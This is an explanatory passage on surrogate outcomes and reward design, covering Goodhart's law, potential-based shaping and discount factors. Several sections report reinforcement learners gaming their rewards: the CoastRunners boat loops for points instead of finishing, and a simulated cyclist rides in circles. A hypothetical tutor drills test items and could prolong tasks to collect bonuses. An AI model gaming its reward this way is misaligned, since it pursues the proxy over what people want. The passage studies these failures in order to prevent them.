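Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, account for this gap by writing the expected long-term reward as the sum of a surrogate effect, which the early measurements explain, and an action effect, which they don't. Prentice's criterion amounts to setting the action effect to zero. On test data from a music streaming service, estimating both effects gave more accurate results than existing methods that were practical to use. But the method learns the action effect from records of earlier times the system took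 that action, so it offers little help with an action nobody has tried.

Doctors met the paradox in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Its *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that heart attack survivors with premature heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death, but that nobody knew whether treating the beats lowered the risk. The trial randomised patients in whom a drug had already been shown to suppress the beats, so a failure to change the surrogate could not explain a bad result.

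Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, gives the final counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The organisers of a second trial, which tested a third drug, also stopped it because of higher mortality, although the drug suppressed the beats. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, patients on the drugs had arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart about as often as patients on placebo, but were more likely to die from them.

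The trial doesn't show whether suppressing the extra beats helped. The beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, or suppressing them may have helped a little while the drugs did greater harm in another way. In either case, rewarding a policy for reducing extra beats would have been a mistake, because the policy would have prescribed the drugs to more people.

The comparability assumption also matters when an early measure fails, because people can apply the failure too widely. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that most CAST patients had recently had a heart attack and few had had procedures to restore blood flow. Guidelines later warned against flecainide in other kinds of heart disease, even though they lacked relevant data.

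### Checking a surrogate against past experiments

The United States Air Force Academy assigned students to professors at random, which let Carrell and West estimate professors' effects on grades from records of 10,534 students and 421 professors. Professors who raised grades in introductory calculus tended to lower their students' grades in later courses. Suppose the academy had used the calculus grade as a surrogate for later grades. Among individual students it would presumably have looked excellent, because able students tend to do well in both. But an index fitted to individual students would have tended to reward the professors who lowered later grades.

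The professors' backgrounds fit this pattern. Students of less experienced teachers without a doctorate did better in the current course and worse afterwards.

Carrell and West's review of research on schools describes a milder problem, in which early gains fade. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raises that year's test scores by about 0.1 standard deviations. One study found that only a fifth of such gains lasted into the following year, which would leave 0.02. Another found that in mathematics about half lasted one year and none lasted two. A designer can correct for fading by multiplying the early effect by a fraction, but no positive multiplier could have corrected the early effect at the academy, because it had the wrong sign.

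Testing a surrogate therefore means checking, across many treatments, whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Online platforms have the most practice at this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most did not consider reversals between early and late effects a common problem. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself.

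This is reassuring for a platform that wants more activity in two months, but less so for a designer who cares about welfare, because the exceptions were concentrated in changes to content quality. When Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users, they saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

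Chance can make a worthless surrogate pass the check. In an experiment on a change that does nothing, one group may happen to contain more enthusiastic users, who will click more this week and also stay longer this year. Over many such experiments, the early and late differences will be correlated even though no change had any effect. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment at random into two halves, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. The real effect is the same in both halves, but the chance differences are independent, so they no longer create a correlation.

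An index learned only from experiments needs at least as many experiments as it has components, and few platforms have run enough long ones. Because teams stop obviously bad changes early, a surrogate gets the least testing on harmful changes, where a mistake would hurt users most.

Old observational records are a poor substitute for experiments. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, researchers tried many methods for estimating the long-term effect from ordinary usage data. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. But Sigerson and colleagues report that two organisations made good launch decisions with indices fitted to such data. A biased index can still be used to choose the better of two options if the bias doesn't change their order.

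### Predicting which podcasts people will keep

Spotify used to recommend the podcast a user was most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, changed the score to

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected days of return)

where the second part counts the days on which the user comes back to the show within about two months. If one show has a 10% chance of a first listen and 2 expected return days, it scores 0.3. A show with a 6% chance and 9 return days scores 0.6 and wins, although fewer people will try it.

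The first listen is the surrogate here, and the show's record with earlier listeners is used to predict the late outcome from it. This requires a version of Prentice's criterion, meaning that someone who tries a show because Spotify recommended it must go on to listen as much as a similar person who found it by searching. That could easily have been false, since people who search for something usually want it more. When the researchers tested it, their predictions almost perfectly matched what listeners in the experiment went on to do.

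In the first test, each user received one recommendation. For 37% of users, every method picked the same show. Among the rest, the new score reduced first listens but increased time spent with the recommended show over 60 days by 81% and the number of active days by 32%. A second test changed one row of recommendations on the home screen for nine weeks. Total podcast listening rose by 1.7% in the eighth week, so the new listening did not simply replace other podcasts. The gain took weeks to appear, so an early measurement would have badly underestimated it.

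The method had a weakness with new shows, because a show released last week doesn't have 60 days of data yet. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019) had studied a similar problem with e-books in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*. They wanted to predict within a day whether buyers would finish a book within 90 days. They used one model to predict how far buyers of a given book will read on the first day, and another to predict from that early progress whether they will finish. The first can learn from each day's sales, and the second can learn from all the older books. Because the link between early progress and finishing varies by book, they added a correction for each book, and the corrected version predicted best on both of their data sets.

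*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses each day's data as it comes in. A bandit is a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. The paper's bandit starts with a belief about each new show, based on how listening to older shows developed over 60 days, and revises it daily.

As a simplified example, suppose shows of this kind average 6 active days per listener, with a standard deviation of 3. An estimate based on the first listeners' behaviour is 12 days, also with an uncertainty of 3, so the two figures get equal weight and the revised estimate is 9. If more data still indicates 12 days but cuts the uncertainty to 1, the data gets nine times the weight of the starting belief, and the estimate rises to 11.4. The learner can therefore favour a promising show within days without relying entirely on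 its first few listeners.

In simulations with real listening data, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with using a simple surrogate, whether the listener came back on the second day. A learner using that surrogate kept choosing worse shows, however much data it collected. Their method did almost as well as an imaginary learner that could see all 60 days of results immediately. This advantage depended on data from older shows. When the method started with an uninformed belief instead, it did no better than waiting 60 days for the full result.

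Spotify then tested the method on podcast recommendations in an experiment with hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, each recommendation led to over 50% more listening time and active days in the following 60 days than under the previous system. Across all shows, active days rose by 7% and listening time by more than 10%.

The failure of the second-day surrogate is compatible with the platform experts' view that simple early measures are hard to beat, because the tasks are different. The experts mostly wanted to know whether a change would help or hurt, which a crude measure can often show. A recommender has to rank hundreds of shows, and small prediction errors change the order.

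### Whether return visits measure welfare

Google chose surrogates for a less specific outcome, whether people come to visit a platform more often. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed 2 million infrequent visitors to a platform with billions of users. Only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later, so this outcome was too rare and too slow to reward directly.

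The researchers looked for behaviours in the first four weeks that predicted whether a user would become a frequent visitor. Given one user who did and one who didn't, their model picked the one who did 69% of the time. To reduce the risk of choosing a behaviour that merely accompanies heavy use, they repeated the analysis among users with similar activity. How varied a user's topics were and how soon the user returned to the homepage remained among the strongest predictors.

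They then put each into the reward of a working recommender. They measured variety by entropy, which rises as a person's viewing spreads over more topics, and multiplied the ordinary reward by e^(5 × the change in entropy). An item that raised entropy by 0.1 earned about 1.65 times its normal reward. The choice of measure mattered because the number of topics per item viewed fell as people became frequent visitors, while entropy rose. In live experiments, both rewards increased visits, which is much stronger evidence than the original correlations.

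The researchers assume that people return more often when their experience improves, and some evidence supports this. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into rewording their queries but gradually came back less often. Return visits therefore revealed the problem, even though counting searches would have made the worse version look better.

But people can also return to a service less often because it has helped them. A tutor whose students learn to work alone should expect to see less of them, and a policy rewarded for return visits would learn to keep students dependent. People may also return out of habit. In the trial, ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, although many had presumably been returning every day.

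A better surrogate can't solve this, because it only makes the system better at producing visits. Spotify's tests are limited in the same way, since they show that people spent much more time with the recommended podcasts, but not what that time replaced outside the app or whether listeners were glad of it. A company that wants to treat visits as a sign of welfare has to test visits as a surrogate too. It would need to make several randomised changes that affect how often people return, measure how those people's lives go, and find that the changes that raised visits also raised welfare.

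### When the policy starts to optimise the surrogate

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. In surrogate-index terms, this is a failure of comparability. The old records show which late outcomes followed each early score under the old policy, when nobody was trying to raise that score. A new policy may reach the same score in a different way, so the same late outcomes may not follow.

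Suppose the tutor's test a week later always uses the same five types of problem. Under the old policy, students who scored 9 understood the subject, and the rule correctly predicted that they would score 75 a year later. A tutor trained to maximise the rule's prediction learns to drill those five types, which raises the average test score from 5 to 9. The rule still predicts 75, but the students may do no better next year than the 55 they would have scored without the drilling. The designer fitted the rule correctly, and it was accurate until the tutor began to optimise its prediction.

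Sigerson and colleagues describe a case from industry. Activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, so a team tries to raise activity on day 7 by sending a notification every seven days. The notifications raise this surrogate, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 well.

Spotify's measure is harder to exploit in this way, because a recommendation can't by itself make someone return to a show for weeks. Spotify's system also keeps learning from what listeners do. Zhang and colleagues refitted every version of the recommender in their experiment on the same regular schedule, for example daily.

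No single refitting interval suits every system. A sensible rule is to refit whenever a new group's late outcomes arrive, and to distrust the old fit after any change that gives the policy a new way to raise the surrogate. For example, a surrogate learned from experiments with notifications can mislead when the next experiment alters the ranking of posts. For the tutor, even monthly refitting would rely on students who finished at least a year ago. If the policy changes every three months, the fit will always be several versions behind. Tests at one, three and six months would shorten this lag, and a long-running experiment can check for any error that remains.

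Several signs can warn a designer before the final outcomes are in, or soon after:

- Students with the same early score do differently later depending on which policy taught them. This is a direct violation of Prentice's criterion.
- The surrogate rises while related measures stay flat, such as when scores improve after a week but not after a month.
- Early scores move outside the range in the old records, so the prediction is an extrapolation.
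- The gap between predicted and actual outcomes grows with each new group.

An estimate from an index can have a narrow margin of error and still be wrong. Such estimates often look more precise than estimates from the real outcome, because the index leaves out most of the variation in people's later lives. The margin covers only chance, not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. With the drug in the table, a larger trial would only have made the researchers more certain of a gain of 2, even though every patient lost 1.

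## Adding intermediate rewards without changing what is best

Even a good surrogate may arrive only after many steps. The tutor gives dozens of replies before the student takes the test a week later, and a robot may wander for hours before it first reaches its goal. Designers often add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for progress. They train the policy on the main reward plus the shaping rewards, but judge it on the main reward alone. If the shaping rewards are badly chosen, the policy can earn more by collecting them than by finishing the task.

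### Rewards for progress that went wrong

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward each time it headed towards the goal.

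In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a cyclist on a short track. The cyclist loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forwards now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. With unlimited time, the cyclist can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

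OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The learner found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats, and did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

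DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That description fits the bicycle better than the boat. Randløv and Alstrøm added a bonus to a task they had defined, whereas OpenAI used the game's own score and assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing quickly. A designer would have to reward finishing before shaping could help the boat finish.

Some designers now use language models to write reward functions, and these can contain the same mistake. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can favour delaying the end of a task. For example, a tutor that earns a point for each hint can score higher by keeping the student from finishing. Giving the bonus only once prevents the policy from collecting it repeatedly, but even a single bonus can change which course of action scores highest.

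### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping that avoids these loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential on Klassen's track rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discounting, a step forwards still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any intermediate rewards.

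The same cancellation happens along any path. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

because Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear twice with opposite signs. Over n steps, therefore,

shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The learner can't influence Φ(s₀), the potential of the state it starts in. If the term for the final state is zero, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays best and nearly best policies stay nearly best.

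The guarantee has several conditions:

- Each episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, or the task continues forever with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, so that the final term shrinks to nothing.
- The shaping formula uses the same γ as the return the designer cares about.
- The potential depends on the state, and not on which action the learner takes there.
- The potential stays fixed during training.

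Designers often cut training into episodes of limited length, which can easily break the first condition. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the final term then depends on where the learner stops. If time runs out while the cyclist is in a state with a potential of 9, it keeps 9 points for getting there, even if it was on a bad route. One remedy, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) attributes to Grześ, is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, so that the last step takes the 9 points back.

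Researchers have relaxed the other conditions with mixed success. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that also depend on time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that a later method for turning other kinds of bonus into potentials could change the best policy. They proposed gradually reducing the extra rewards to zero by the end of training.

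Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an extra reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and isn't potential-based, there is some environment and main reward for which adding it makes the originally best policy score worse than another. Such an extra reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know the task well to be sure.

### Shaping the tutor's reward

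In the tutor example with honest ratings, teaching lowers the current session's rating by 3 points and raises every later rating by 1, so a learner that considers only the current session always tells.

Let k be the number of earlier sessions in which the tutor taught. At the start of session t, each of them will still add 1 point to each of the 11−t sessions that remain, including the current one. The designer can therefore set

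Φ = k(11 − t)

If the tutor tells, k stays the same and the extra reward is k(10−t) − k(11−t) = −k. If it teaches, k rises by 1 and the extra reward is (k+1)(10−t) − k(11−t) = 10 − t − k. The ratings themselves are 8 + k for telling and 5 + k for teaching, so the shaped rewards are

- telling: 8 + k − k = 8
- teaching: 5 + k + 10 − t − k = 15 − t

Neither reward includes the benefit of earlier teaching, because the tutor has already received credit for it. A learner that looks only at the current session compares 14 for teaching with 8 for telling in the first session, and 9 with 8 in the sixth. It therefore teaches through session six, can do either in session seven, and tells after that, which gives the best possible total of 101. The potential is zero before the first session and after the last, so the shaped rewards also add up to 101.

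Shaping does not change the best plan for a learner that counts all ten sessions, but it has to change which action the one-step learner prefers. It can do so because the formula uses the γ of the ten-session problem, which is 1. If the designer had used the one-step learner's γ of 0, the extra reward would have been −Φ for both actions, so the tutor would have kept choosing to tell.

Shaping also preserves any mistake in the main reward. In the variant where each session of teaching adds 6 points of benefit after the last rating, the ratings wrongly rank telling first. Any potential that ends at zero keeps telling first for a learner that counts rewards over the whole course. The designer could set Φ = 6k and not return it to zero at the end. Teaching would then be worth 11 points and telling 8. But this changes the main reward, so the designer needs the same evidence for the 6 points as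 for any other prediction of a late benefit.

### Where the potential comes from

The tutor's potential works so well because it equals the optimal value function (the highest return available from each state), apart from an amount that depends only on the session number. If a designer uses the optimal value function itself as the potential, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. The learner can then choose the best action by comparing expected immediate rewards, but the designer has to know the long-run values that the learner was supposed to discover.

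A rough estimate can still help. Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They assumed that each step brings the learner about 0.8 squares closer to the goal, so a state 10 squares away has a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5. In their experiments, even half this estimate sped up learning. For a tutor, the estimate might come from past students' results or from an overseer's approval of replies that seem likely to help the student later.

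How much an error in Φ matters depends on the learner. Suppose each session of teaching adds 1 point to every later rating, but the tutor's designer believes it adds c points and sets Φ = ck(11−t). The one-step learner then teaches whenever c(10−t) is greater than 3.

| Believed gain per later session (c) | What the one-step learner does | Total of true ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Always tells | 80 |
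| 0.4 | Teaches twice, then tells | 91 |
| 1 | Teaches six times, then tells | 101 |
| 2 | Teaches eight times, then tells | 100 |

A learner that counts all ten sessions can still reach 101 in every row, given enough training, because the theorem holds for any potential that ends at zero. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the one-step learner, which in this example loses much more when the designer underestimates the benefit of teaching than when the designer overestimates it.

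Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why farsighted learners can recover from a bad potential. Many of them keep a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect on their updates as adding the potential to these estimates before training begins, so experience can correct a bad potential as it would any other poor initial estimate.

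*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the learner's current value estimate as the potential instead of asking the designer for that guess. This avoids the need for expert knowledge, but the potential now changes during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews many methods that revise their extra rewards during training and finds that theory gives limited guidance on how they behave in modern systems. These systems often store old experiences and learn from them again. If some stored rewards use an older potential and others use the current one, the extra terms may no longer cancel.

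### Giving people the points

Shaping can also help people who choose whatever pays more now. In the coin game described earlier, button A always pays 3 coins more than button B, but each press of B adds 1 coin to each of the next ten rounds. Suppose the potential is the number of coins that past presses of B will still add. Ignoring the end of the game, the shaped reward is then 3 for A and 10 for B in every round. Always pressing A or always pressing B also earns those amounts per round in the long run, so a player who picks the button with the higher shaped reward does well.

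*Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on people. A computer worked out the long-term value of each possible step and awarded points so that the best step in the long run also earned the most points immediately. In four increasingly realistic experiments, people who received these points made better decisions faster. They also procrastinated less, finished more of their work on time and spent less time on unimportant tasks.

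The method suits procrastination because someone who puts off a report usually knows that it matters and lacks only a reward for starting. A computer can also calculate the values for a short list of tasks with known deadlines, but not for a choice of career, where nobody has a reliable model of what each step leads to. Points based on a mistaken value could lead people to make worse choices, since those who follow the points without thinking ahead have no more protection from the error than the one-step tutor.

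### When the designer's own goal is a poor reward

Potential-based shaping assumes that the learner should end up with the policy that is best by the designer's goal. A limited learner may never get there, however long it trains. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask which reward gives the best results when a particular learner pursues it. They call this the optimal reward problem:

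r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here r is a reward the designer could build in, and h is the learner's history over a lifetime of pursuing r. F(h) is the designer's score for that history, called fitness. The average E covers the environments the learner might face and chance events within them. The designer's own goal is one of the candidate rewards, so the best candidate can never do worse than that goal and can do much better.

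In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees a worm only when they are on the same square. It plans far ahead, but it wrongly treats what it can currently see as a full description of the situation, so it doesn't remember which corridors it has just found empty. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

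The researchers compared rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part rewards doing something it hasn't done recently.

| Reward built into the bird | β₁ | β₂ | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only (the designer's goal) | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
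| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime. Its faulty model led it to expect food where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. The most successful bird's reward gave much more weight to variety than to food, which kept it searching the corridors systematically.

Using a potential to preserve the best policy could not have produced this result, because the bird was unable to find that policy. The reward for variety had to change its behaviour permanently. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) compared the bird with a planner that tracked where the worm might be. In their longer runs, the bird with the best reward ate about 65% as many worms as this planner.

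They also varied how far ahead a bird could plan when it could see the worm. A reward for variety made no difference to a bird that didn't plan. It helped considerably at intermediate planning depths, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Once the bird could look eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, no reward could improve on the designer's goal.

A reward that helps one learner can make a more capable one do worse. Suppose the designer of the tutor adds 4 points to every session of teaching. In the first session, the one-step learner now compares 9 points for teaching with 8 for telling. It always teaches, which raises the total of true ratings from 80 to 95. A learner that counts all ten sessions would have earned 101 without the bonus. With the bonus, teaching in session t is worth 11−t points more than telling over the rest of the course, so this learner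 also teaches in all ten sessions and its total falls to 95. A designer who upgrades the learner should remove the bonus or test it again.

Finding the optimal reward also takes a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues simulated whole lifetimes for each candidate reward, and in another experiment they tried 54,000 candidates. A designer can't run such a search on real students and would need a simulator, whose errors could mislead the search, as they can with simulated hindsight.

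### Partial credit for language models

Shaping theory is mostly about which policy has the highest return. For language models, a more pressing issue is often which behaviour training finds first. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that score above the current average. In their simplest model, the push on each output is

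push = current probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose a tutor can give three kinds of reply. A guiding question is best and has a true reward of 1, a worked answer is mediocre at 0.8, and anything else gets −1. If their starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69, the average reward is −0.44. The push towards each reply is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the guiding question and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the worked answer. Training therefore pushes about 26 times as strongly towards worked answers, even though every reward is correct.

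If the designer gives worked answers −1 instead, the average falls to −0.98. The push on the guiding question is now 0.020, while the push on the worked answer is slightly negative. The false reward helps the tutor reach the better reply. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Their proof uses a simplified model with exact calculations and a single prompt, so it doesn't show how much time a chatbot would save.

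Experiments with real language models support the general idea. The researchers trained a small model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version earned half a point for each instruction it followed, and the other earned a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit could end up following only that one, while the model trained with the stricter reward could learn both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed.

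Partial credit therefore isn't always a safe way to encourage progress. A designer should check how often the model already produces the full behaviour. If it never does, rewarding only full success teaches it nothing. If it sometimes does but produces a partial version far more often, rewarding the partial version may make the full behaviour harder to learn.

These results also make it harder to judge a proxy by how well it ranks outputs. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on training. An error on an output the model almost never produces is usually benign, as is a wrong score that stays below the average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models and found that a measure that did not penalize some harmless errors usually predicted the results better than ranking accuracy. But its correlation with the true improvement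 stayed below 0.4, so neither measure replaces testing the trained model.

### Pleasure as a guide to fitness

Singh and colleagues see evolution as a designer that faces the optimal reward problem. Its score is reproductive success, which comes too late and too rarely for an animal to learn from during its life. In their view, animals that enjoy eating, sex, play and exploration can learn much faster, because the pleasure is immediate and these activities tended to lead to offspring in their ancestors' environments.

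Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show how much the size of an intermediate reward can matter. Their simulated animal gains fitness only while it isn't hungry, but it can't eat when it is thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Of 3,240 possible rewards, the best gave the animal 0.04 points less for being both hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. Animals with no penalty for thirst did less well. Those with too large a penalty also did badly, because they avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

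In the 54,000-reward experiment, the animal had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best reward still favoured opening them, so animals with this reward played with empty boxes for 10,000 steps and were ready when the food appeared. The researchers compare this to childhood play. A shaping reward that faded as the animal learned would have stopped the play too early.

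These simulations show that evolution could have favoured such pleasures, but not that human pleasures evolved this way. If the account is right, pleasure evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, and it need not track how well a person's life goes. A strong taste for sugar, for example, may have helped people when sugar was scarce but may harm them now that it is cheap.

In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) use the same framework to explain why people get used to good things and keep comparing what they have with something better. They gave simulated learners a reward with three parts: what the learner received (the objective reward), how that compared with what the learner had expected, and how that compared with a level the learner aspired to. In many environments, these agents learned faster and collected more objective reward than agents given only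 the objective reward. They were also less happy, as measured by the reward they experienced.

Comparison helps because it discourages settling for the first acceptable option. A learner that receives 8 but aspires to 10 has a shortfall of 2, so it keeps exploring and may find the 10. By then its expectations may also have risen, so the 10 feels less good than it would have at first. Too much comparison made the learners do worse when their aspirations rose unchecked or when they had many similar options.

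This is a possible explanation of dissatisfaction, not direct evidence about people, because a program's total reward doesn't measure human happiness. But it suggests a problem with ratings. If students judge each session against what they have come to expect, a tutor's ratings may stay flat even as it steadily improves their lives. A tutor that tried to keep ratings high would then have a reason to keep expectations low. A designer can guard against this by also measuring what students can do, which doesn't fall just because they get used to it.

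## Setting the discount factor and the horizon

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for a given discount factor γ, but someone still has to choose γ. The ten-session tutor could use γ = 1 because the course ended and the total stayed finite. Many systems have no fixed last step, so their designers pick a value below 1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) observes that researchers usually treat γ as a fixed or tunable setting and give little thought to how it changes what the system learns.

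### How far ahead a discounted learner looks

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. At γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, so the learner gives the whole future as much weight as an undiscounted learner gives 100 steps.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps later | Steps that hold 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 29 |
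| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 2,995 |

Over a third of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so it isn't a cut-off. *AIXIjs* (2017) defines the horizon more strictly, as the distance that covers a chosen share of the total return. For a 95% share, this horizon is about three times as long.

These figures are in steps, not days. If a tutor gives 20 replies a session and each reply is a step, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of five sessions. If a designer later treats each session as one step but leaves γ at 0.99, the horizon grows to 100 sessions, perhaps without the designer noticing.

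### A threshold in the tutor example

Suppose the tutor with honest ratings has no last session. Teaching still costs 3 points now and adds 1 point to every later rating. The discounted value of that gain is

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ)

Teaching is the better choice only if the discounted gain is more than 3 points, which requires γ to be above 0.75. The gain is worth 2.85 points at γ = 0.74, so the tutor always tells, and 3.17 points at γ = 0.76, so the tutor always teaches. The effective horizon grows only from 3.8 sessions to 4.2, but after 100 sessions the tutor who tells has collected 800 points and the one who teaches has collected 5,450.

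The threshold is higher when the lasting gain is smaller. If each session of teaching adds g points to every later rating, γ has to exceed 3/(3+g), which is 0.968 for a gain of 0.1 and 0.997 for a gain of 0.01. A learner with a typical γ of 0.99 would therefore not choose to teach for a gain of 0.01, even though that gain would eventually add up to many times the 3 points lost.

Other researchers have found similar switches. In *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learner can repeat a printer loop that averages 1 point a step or a mail loop that averages 2. It picks the printer loop when γ is below about 0.80. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values gathering information with one that plans only for reward. At γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and a bandit task because the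 horizon ended before the agent could make enough observations to benefit from them. At γ = 0.99, the information-gathering agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on the diagnosis task and 22 points higher on the bandit task.

The preferred policy can also switch more than once as γ rises, as *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows with a fork in a path. For example, suppose plan A pays 2 now and 6 two steps later, while plan B pays 7 after one step. A is better when γ is below 0.5, B is better between 0.5 and 0.67, and A is better again above that. A designer who tested only 0.4 and 0.9 would wrongly conclude that γ made no difference.

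### Discounting as a preference and as a learning aid

Designers use the discount factor γ to specify how much later rewards matter, and also to make learning faster and more stable. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) calls the discount factor inherent when it describes the problem and artificial when it is only part of the solution method.

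An inherent discount can represent the chance that a process will stop. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of leaving after each session, and teaching loses 3 points now but gains 1 point in each later session the student attends. Then γ = 0.8, and the gain is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 points, more than the 3 points lost. But a designer who trains the tutor on simulated students who already leave at this rate, and also sets γ to 0.8, counts the risk twice. The weight is then multiplied by 0.64 each session, the gain is worth only 1.8 points, and the tutor tells the student the answer instead of teaching. A constant γ is also wrong if students leave more often when the tutor teaches, so modeling departures directly is safer.

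Since there is little reason to discount welfare for delay alone, an inherent γ for lifetime welfare should usually be close to 1. But learning is harder when γ is that high. Many algorithms start with rough value estimates and repeatedly recalculate them, and each full round is only guaranteed to shrink the largest error to γ times its previous size. Cutting the error to a hundredth can take 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. At γ = 1 this guarantee disappears. A high γ also makes the estimates noisier, because each one depends on more chance events. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard algorithm failed once γ rose above 0.99, even though the task ended after a limited number of steps.

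*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) explains one way a lower γ helps. For several common algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent, after some rescaling, to keeping the higher γ and adding a penalty on large value estimates. The penalty reduces the influence of a few lucky results on those estimates. In the paper's experiments, this helped most when data were scarce and covered the possible states evenly.

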